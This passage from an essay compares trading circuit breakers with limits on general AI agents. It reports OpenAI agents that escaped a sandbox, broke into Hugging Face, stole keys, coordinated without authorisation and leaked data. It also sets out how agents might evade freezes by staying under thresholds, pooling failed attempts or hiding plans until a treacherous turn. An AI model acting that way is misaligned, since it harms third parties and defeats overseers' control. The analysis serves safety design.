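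At the pace of 11 July, agents could take about 320 actions in that hour. They needed nearly 13 hours to gain wide control at Hugging Face, so a response within an hour would have been soon enough. Agents working ten times as fast would need less than 80 minutes, which would leave very little time to spare for a person who has just woken up.

The rule also depends on what counts as a false alert. The June alert was accurate, and the staff who examined it understood where it came from. They might have reached the same decision under the new rule if they regarded hacking during a hacking test as harmless. OpenAI is therefore drawing up a list of behaviour, including unauthorised coordination between agents, that staff must report to more senior people.

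After OpenAI decided to stop the model, it had to find every copy. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the model and closely related models, but on 29 July they found one more version and shut that down too. OpenAI has removed the shared service from its research systems, and it now requires high-risk code to run behind two independent layers of network restrictions.

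The search for earlier incidents has taken much longer. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that by late September OpenAI had notified dozens of other organisations about its agents' activity. The agents had bypassed security controls in some cases and only posted unwanted material on websites in others. On 25 September, 74 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, OpenAI added that, before the new safeguards were in place, agents had sent training and test data to outside services. OpenAI's timeline dates the earliest outside activity to 26 May, so some organisations may have waited months to hear from the company.

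OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* described the July break-in as the most severe case the company had found so far. OpenAI said the review was still under way and would take considerable time.

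## Where the precedent holds for general AI agents and where it fails

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI began building a system that would end a test automatically if nobody answered an alert. Exchanges and brokers have used automatic stops for years, and several writers cite their experience as a reason to put similar limits on AI agents. The argument runs as follows:

1. Trading programs acted within intervals too short for people to correct them.
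2. The worst losses depended on that speed gap.
3. What limited the losses was automatic, and people had set it up beforehand and outside the trading program.
4. General AI agents will have a similar speed gap.
5. General AI agents therefore need similar limits.

Even if the first four statements are true, the fifth doesn't quite follow. CME's five-second pause is evidence for pausing AI agents only if whatever made it work there is also present where the agents act.

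### Who argues from the precedent

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom treated the 2010 flash crash as a small preview of the trouble people might have with machines far more capable than themselves. He wrote that automation helped cause the crash but also helped end it, because CME's trading pause started automatically. Its designers had correctly expected that trouble could come too fast for people to respond, so they built the pause to start without human action. Bostrom concluded that safety functions must be in place beforehand and run by themselves. The blog post *Book Review* (2026) quotes this passage and asks where those functions are now.

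Bostrom was right about the timing, but CME had predicted how fast a crash could happen better than how it would unfold. CME's rule took effect only after most of the fall was over.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, worry more about many agents reacting to one another. They describe the crash as a feedback loop, in which the programs responded to a market that their own trades were changing. They expect more instability as fast agents multiply, because competition pushes firms to use agents much faster than their overseers. They suggest that regulators could require a pause when a group of agents crosses a set threshold, or make the agents return to an earlier strategy. For the most important systems, regulators might also stagger model updates or limit how many agents interact, perhaps by charging more when traffic is heavy.

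Their account of the crash is simpler than the evidence supports. They write that high-frequency programs are widely acknowledged to have contributed, but the 2017 paper they cite, by Kirilenko and his co-authors, avoids causal conclusions. The most likely trigger was a fund manager's selling program, which wasn't competing on speed.

Phil Venables was head of information security at Goldman Sachs for 17 years and later held the same post at Google Cloud. In Alice's podcast interview *The Former Google Cloud CISO's Take on AI*, he says that banks always put independent checks around their trading algorithms to detect and block any that go wrong. He wants the same for AI agents, partly because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Rules that must always give the same result therefore belong outside the model, in the systems it acts on. For example, a payment system should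 refuse a forbidden payment whether the request comes from the company's own agent, a supplier's agent or an employee.

Venables now invests in security start-ups, so he has an interest in the demand for such controls. His "always" also overstates the banks' and brokers' record, since Knight Capital had a $2 million limit that wasn't connected to anything. But the best evidence from trading supports his view of where controls should go. A separate check between Knight's order program and the exchanges would have stopped its losses almost at once, and the most effective controls in Wang and Saxena's simulation sat between the language model and the broker.

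### Fast machines and slow organisations

Nobody can correct a single order that a machine sends within nanoseconds. Most large losses built up over many orders, though, and their size depended on two things:

harm = harm per minute × minutes until somebody stops it

A human response takes minutes because someone has to notice the problem, understand it and decide what to do. No person can respond in time when a price collapses and recovers in less than a second. Speed mattered a great deal at Knight too, but its staff had 45 minutes to respond, and nobody had acted on a series of e-mails sent before that. OpenAI's agents worked far more slowly than Knight's program, yet OpenAI didn't get its first alert for more than a week.

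The worst losses did depend on machines acting faster than people responded, but at Knight and OpenAI the organisation's slowness explains that gap at least as well as the machine's speed. In *Useful Is Not Governable*, the newsletter writer meelod similarly treats Knight's ignored e-mails as a failure between the program and the institution around it. In meelod's view, once a machine acts by itself, people have to stop approving each action and instead design the conditions under which it can act.

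People may not override an automated system even when they have time to. Hammond and colleagues recount how an automated American missile-defence system shot down a British plane during the Iraq war in 2003, killing both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system and decided to trust it. That was long enough to press a button, but probably not to find independent evidence that the system was wrong. People's tendency to defer to machines, called automation bias, is a reason for automatic limits that has little to do with speed.

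### Automatic limits that failed

CME's pause and Citigroup's hard limits fit the argument well. Both were automatic, people had set them long before, and the programs they restrained couldn't switch them off. But the same is true of China's circuit breaker of January 2016, which halted trading twice in four days without calming the market, and of the American price bands of August 2015, which repeatedly paused trading in some funds as their prices recovered.

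Limits that lacked these features mostly did worse. Knight's account limit and Citigroup's soft warnings depended on people, and Power Peg's counter was part of the program it had to stop.

The record therefore supports a weaker claim than the argument makes. A limit probably needs to be automatic, preset and outside the program, but it can have all three features and still fail. The successful limits also measured something close to the harm they were meant to prevent, and triggering them did little damage. Citigroup's limit checked whether an order was worth more than $2 billion, and blocking the order hurt nobody. A price band, by contrast, responds the same way to a panic as to bad news.

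People also helped stop some errors. At Citigroup, automatic limits held back most of a mistaken basket of orders long enough for the trader to cancel the rest by hand.

### Why slow agents still outrun people

AI agents don't act as fast as trading programs. Even on their busiest day at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents together took only one recorded action every 11 seconds. People fall behind agents more because it takes time to understand what an agent is doing than because the agent acts quickly.

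OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* contrasts agents with employees and ordinary software. Employees can use judgement and ask for help. Ordinary software is much faster but usually follows a path its developers laid down. Agents act at the speed of software, but they interpret new information and choose actions their developers may not have expected. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, says in an issue brief that the best agents can now reliably carry out long sequences of actions, using other programs and remembering earlier sessions.

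Suppose a reviewer needs one minute to judge each action of an agent that acts every 11 seconds. After an hour, the agent has taken about 327 actions and the reviewer has checked 60. Even if the agent stopped then, clearing the backlog would take about another four and a half hours. A minute may also be too short, because an agent's command can look harmless until the reviewer knows what the agent did ten steps earlier, whereas an order to sell 300 shares is easy to understand.

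General agents do act faster than people can follow, but remedies designed for microsecond trading won't close that gap. IEX's 350-microsecond delay would be useless, while a program that reads the agents' reasoning might help a great deal. Hammond and colleagues point out that agents have an advantage over others if they don't wait for people, so the gap will probably grow. The size of that advantage depends on the work. A shopping agent may win a sale by replying first, but a scientist gains little from getting an analysis two seconds sooner.

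### What markets have that other places lack

Every order to an exchange specifies a security, a quantity, whether to buy or sell, and often a price. A program can make terrible mistakes in that format, but because it can't do anything outside it, a broker can list most of the ways an order might be harmful.

Suppose an agent pays a company's bills. The payment system refuses anything over $10,000 and stops the agent after $50,000 a day, which would prevent a repeat of Knight's runaway buying. But the agent can also edit the list of suppliers. If a forged e-mail persuades it to change a supplier's bank details, the next payments go to a thief and stay within both limits. The company can add a check on changes to bank details, but then it has to anticipate the next way to steal money within the limits. JPMorganChase's *Securing the next generation of AI agents* (2026) argues that controls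 must operate at the moment an agent acts and produce records that show any tampering. That is good advice, but such a control would catch this fraud only if somebody had already written a rule about bank details.

An exchange can also halt trading for everyone at once, but no equivalent authority can halt a war. In *Army of None* (2018), the military analyst Paul Scharre describes the danger of a "flash war", in which opposing sides' autonomous weapons react to one another and the fighting escalates before people can step in.

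Armed forces may not even want an outside authority that can halt their systems. Hammond and colleagues describe Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union built to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders could no longer order one. A threat to retaliate is more convincing if the enemy believes that nobody can stop it, so each side has a reason to make its own system hard to stop. If both sides see this, they may race to commit themselves first. A trading firm, by contrast, fixes its rules in advance to save time, and it loses nothing by keeping a kill switch.

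The problem with most civilian agents is that they act on many organisations' computers and nobody has authority over all of those computers. Finance has less of this problem, even when amateurs build the agents. In CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying*, a Canadian hydrologist who had never traded describes building an agent that trades on prediction markets around the clock without supervision. He warns that regulators are watching banks when the danger may come from thousands of people like him, nearly all using the same few models. His agent's orders still have to go through an exchange, which can refuse them, whereas an agent that sends e-mails or runs code has no comparable final check.

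Markets are also easier to monitor because prices are public and change within moments when something goes wrong. No comparable number changes when an agent copies a private database. A company could count the requests its systems refuse, or the messages between agents that are supposed to work alone, but the normal count depends on the task. A hacking test, for example, produces many refused requests even when the agents are behaving properly.

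Exchanges can also undo some of the damage by cancelling trades, as they did after the flash crash, because ownership of a share is an entry in a record. Agents' bookings can often be reversed too, and so can changes to a file that has a backup. But nobody can undo leaking a password or giving someone the wrong dose of a drug, so limits on actions like these have to take effect before the agent acts.

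### The price of a pause

A halt costs the market little because everyone still owns what they owned before, and most investors can wait 15 minutes. Hospitals and power networks can't stop in the same way. Let *C* be the cost of pausing when nothing is wrong, and *H* the cost of failing to pause when something is. Pausing is worthwhile if the chance of a real fault is greater than

C / (C + H)

Suppose a missed fault would cost either a trading desk or a hospital $100,000. If a needless pause costs the desk $1,000, the desk should pause whenever the chance of a fault is above about 1%. If a needless pause costs the hospital $100,000 because it delays operations, the hospital should pause only when a fault is more likely than not, and by the time anyone is that sure, the harm may already have happened.

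Hammond and colleagues' idea of returning to an earlier strategy suits a hospital better than a halt does. If the agent that schedules operations behaves oddly, an older program or the staff can take over. But this works only if the hospital keeps the old program running and the staff stay in practice. That costs money every day and looks wasteful until the agent fails.

The table sets out which conditions made each market safeguard work and how somebody might supply them for general agents.

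| Safeguard | What made it work in markets | Do general agents meet the condition? | What could supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check on each order | Every order reaches the broker in a fixed format | Mostly for payments and bookings, but not for code or web browsing | Checks in payment systems, databases and network connections |
| Limit on holdings or losses | The broker can add up the risk in dollars from its own records | Only where the harm is financial | Prepaid budgets and limits on what an agent can reach |
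| Halt triggered by price | A public number changes soon after trouble starts | No | Counts of refused requests, new outside connections and messages between agents |
| Halt for everyone | The exchanges can stop all trading together | Only within one platform | A shared marketplace, or cooperation between model suppliers |
| Kill switch | The firm knows where its program is running | Not always | A register of agents, and access keys that expire |
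| Cancelled trades | The exchange keeps the record of trades | For many bookings and backed-up files, but not for leaked data | A waiting period before irreversible actions |
| Batch auction | Waiting a fraction of a second costs most traders little | Yes, for many purchases | A marketplace that holds offers until a deadline |

Robinhood already provides some of these controls. According to Finance Magnates' *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent*, its customers can limit the money and assets an agent can use, watch what it does and disconnect it instantly. The limit on money works while the customer is asleep, but someone has to notice a problem before disconnecting the agent.

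Expiring keys would solve part of the problem OpenAI had in July, when staff found another copy of a model six days after they thought they had stopped every copy. If an agent's access runs out every hour unless a monitoring program renews it, a forgotten copy loses access without anyone having to find it. Expiring keys wouldn't stop an agent that had stolen somebody else's keys, as OpenAI's agents did.

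The companies that run the largest models come closest to having an exchange's power over general agents. An agent using a model hosted by one of these companies has to contact the company's computers at every step, so the company could stop all such agents at once. But doing so would also stop agents doing useful work in hospitals, and the company has no control over agents that run on freely downloadable models.

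### A separate economy for agents

Tomašev and colleagues would create a venue by giving agents their own markets, called sandbox economies. Agents there could pay one another for services, data or computing time, perhaps in a special currency. The main design choice is how permeable to make the boundary, meaning how much events inside can affect the human economy and vice versa. A completely sealed economy would be useless, because agents need to deal with people and ordinary businesses. Tomašev and colleagues want guardrails at the boundary before agents start trading, because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant.

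An invented example shows why a boundary could help with speed. Suppose agents can convert their currency into dollars at a combined rate of no more than $200,000 an hour, and people need three hours to understand a problem and close the exchange. The most that can leave in that time is

$200,000 × 3 = $600,000

This remains true even if the agents become a thousand times faster. The people in charge can set the hourly limit to match how quickly they can respond, which nobody can do for an agent with direct access to a bank account. However, the limit controls only money. Agents could still send stolen data or harmful code across the boundary, and a low limit would also delay honest business.

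Tomašev and colleagues propose three layers of oversight within the economy. AI overseers would enforce basic rules and flag unusual activity. A second automatic layer could freeze an account or a transaction while it gathered the relevant records, and human experts would review only the most difficult or serious cases. Regulators could withdraw an agent's credentials or even outlaw transactions with unregistered agents. The three layers resemble the way exchanges combine automatic halts with staff who decide what to do next. The AI overseers might share the agents' blind spots, though, especially if they ran on the same models. In Wang and Saxena's experiment, a false headline led all three models to sell.

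It would also be hard to keep agents inside a separate market. Tomašev and colleagues note that no single company or government controls how permeable the boundary is. If one firm keeps its agents in the separate market while its rivals' agents deal directly with customers, the cautious firm may lose business. They expect an open agent economy to grow by accident unless people coordinate to prevent it. Similarly, Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for heads of security, warns that when a company refuses to allow agents, employees use them anyway, without monitoring and generally without an off switch.

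Trading programs have little choice about using a venue, because buying a listed share quickly requires an exchange or a similar market. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, got out of the sandbox they were in. Tomašev and colleagues recommend starting with small supervised trials, such as agents that manage a university campus's energy supply or a city's delivery vehicles. A useful trial would give some agents something to gain by crossing the boundary, because a trial in which no agent has a reason to leave doesn't test the boundary.

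### Harm without a crash

Slowing machines down may not be enough, even where someone can do it. Chesterman (2020), in *Move Fast and Break Things*, argues that computers often create legal problems by doing lawful things faster. Divorce records, for example, were public long before the internet, but a curious neighbour had to visit a government office to read one. Searchable databases removed the privacy that this inconvenience provided, without anyone breaking a rule. No crash occurred that could have triggered a circuit breaker.

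Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, finds a similar problem in competition law. Shops' pricing programs can respond to one another so quickly that prices rise as if the shops had secretly agreed to raise them, even though nobody intended this and the programs never communicated. A rule triggered by sudden price changes would miss prices that are steadily too high. He worries that fast AI systems will become uncontainable, unstoppable or undetectable. A pause helps when a system is hard to stop, but not when nobody has detected the harm it causes.

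Slowing things down also has drawbacks. Chesterman expects that slowing the flow of information to contain harmful content would risk undermining the digital economy and bring only short-term relief. Some limits are fairly mild. In 2019, after violence in India linked to false rumours, WhatsApp restricted how many accounts a user could forward a message to. People could still share news, but a rumour needed more people to forward it to spread as far.

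His objection about cost is strongest against delays that affect everyone. Freezing one company's agents for ten minutes, or making an agent wait an hour before it deletes a backup, doesn't slow the rest of the internet. The objection about undetected harm is harder to answer, because somebody has to look for such harm, as economists did to find latency-arbitrage races.

### Programs that plan

A critic could say that the whole comparison is misleading because trading programs didn't plan. If a control had blocked Power Peg's orders, it would have kept working, because the program would only have kept sending them. An AI agent that is blocked may look for another way to complete its task, as OpenAI's agents did.

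In the magnet effect, investors hurry to sell before a trading halt. An AI agent that expected a freeze after a certain amount of activity could similarly do the riskiest part of its task first, or keep each step just below the threshold that triggers the freeze.

An agent's ability to plan makes externally enforced limits more necessary. Nobody can list every plan an agent might come up with, but a $500 budget caps its spending under all of them, as long as it can't get money elsewhere. An instruction in the agent's prompt is weaker because it works only if the agent follows it.

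But planning also makes it harder to trust any particular limit. A broker that tests a limit with a faulty order can expect it to block the same order next time. An agent may try something new. Suppose each new attempt has one chance in a thousand of getting past a control, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

With 1,000 attempts, the chance is 63%. If the system locks the agent out after ten failures, the chance drops to about 1%. But if 700 agents each get ten attempts and share what they learn, it rises to 99.9%, so the system has to count failures across all the agents. These figures treat attempts as independent, but real ones wouldn't be, and agents that learn from each failure would do better.

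An agent's understanding can also make it safer. Unlike Power Peg, it can recognise that a task is outside its role and ask a person, or wait for a doubtful report to be confirmed, as Luna sometimes did in Wang and Saxena's tests. A company could reasonably encourage this behaviour and keep the outside limits for when the agent doesn't ask.

The hardest case is an agent that makes no attempt until it expects to succeed. In what Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn", an AI hides a plan its owner would reject and reveals it only once the AI is too powerful for anyone to resist. Such an agent would pass every test, and the system would have no failures to count. OpenAI's agents were far from this case, since they wrote openly about what they were doing.

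Restricting access in advance is more promising against an agent that hides its plans, because it doesn't depend on knowing what the agent intends. If a company never gives an agent access to its backups, the agent has to obtain that access before it can delete them, which gives the company another chance to notice what it is doing.
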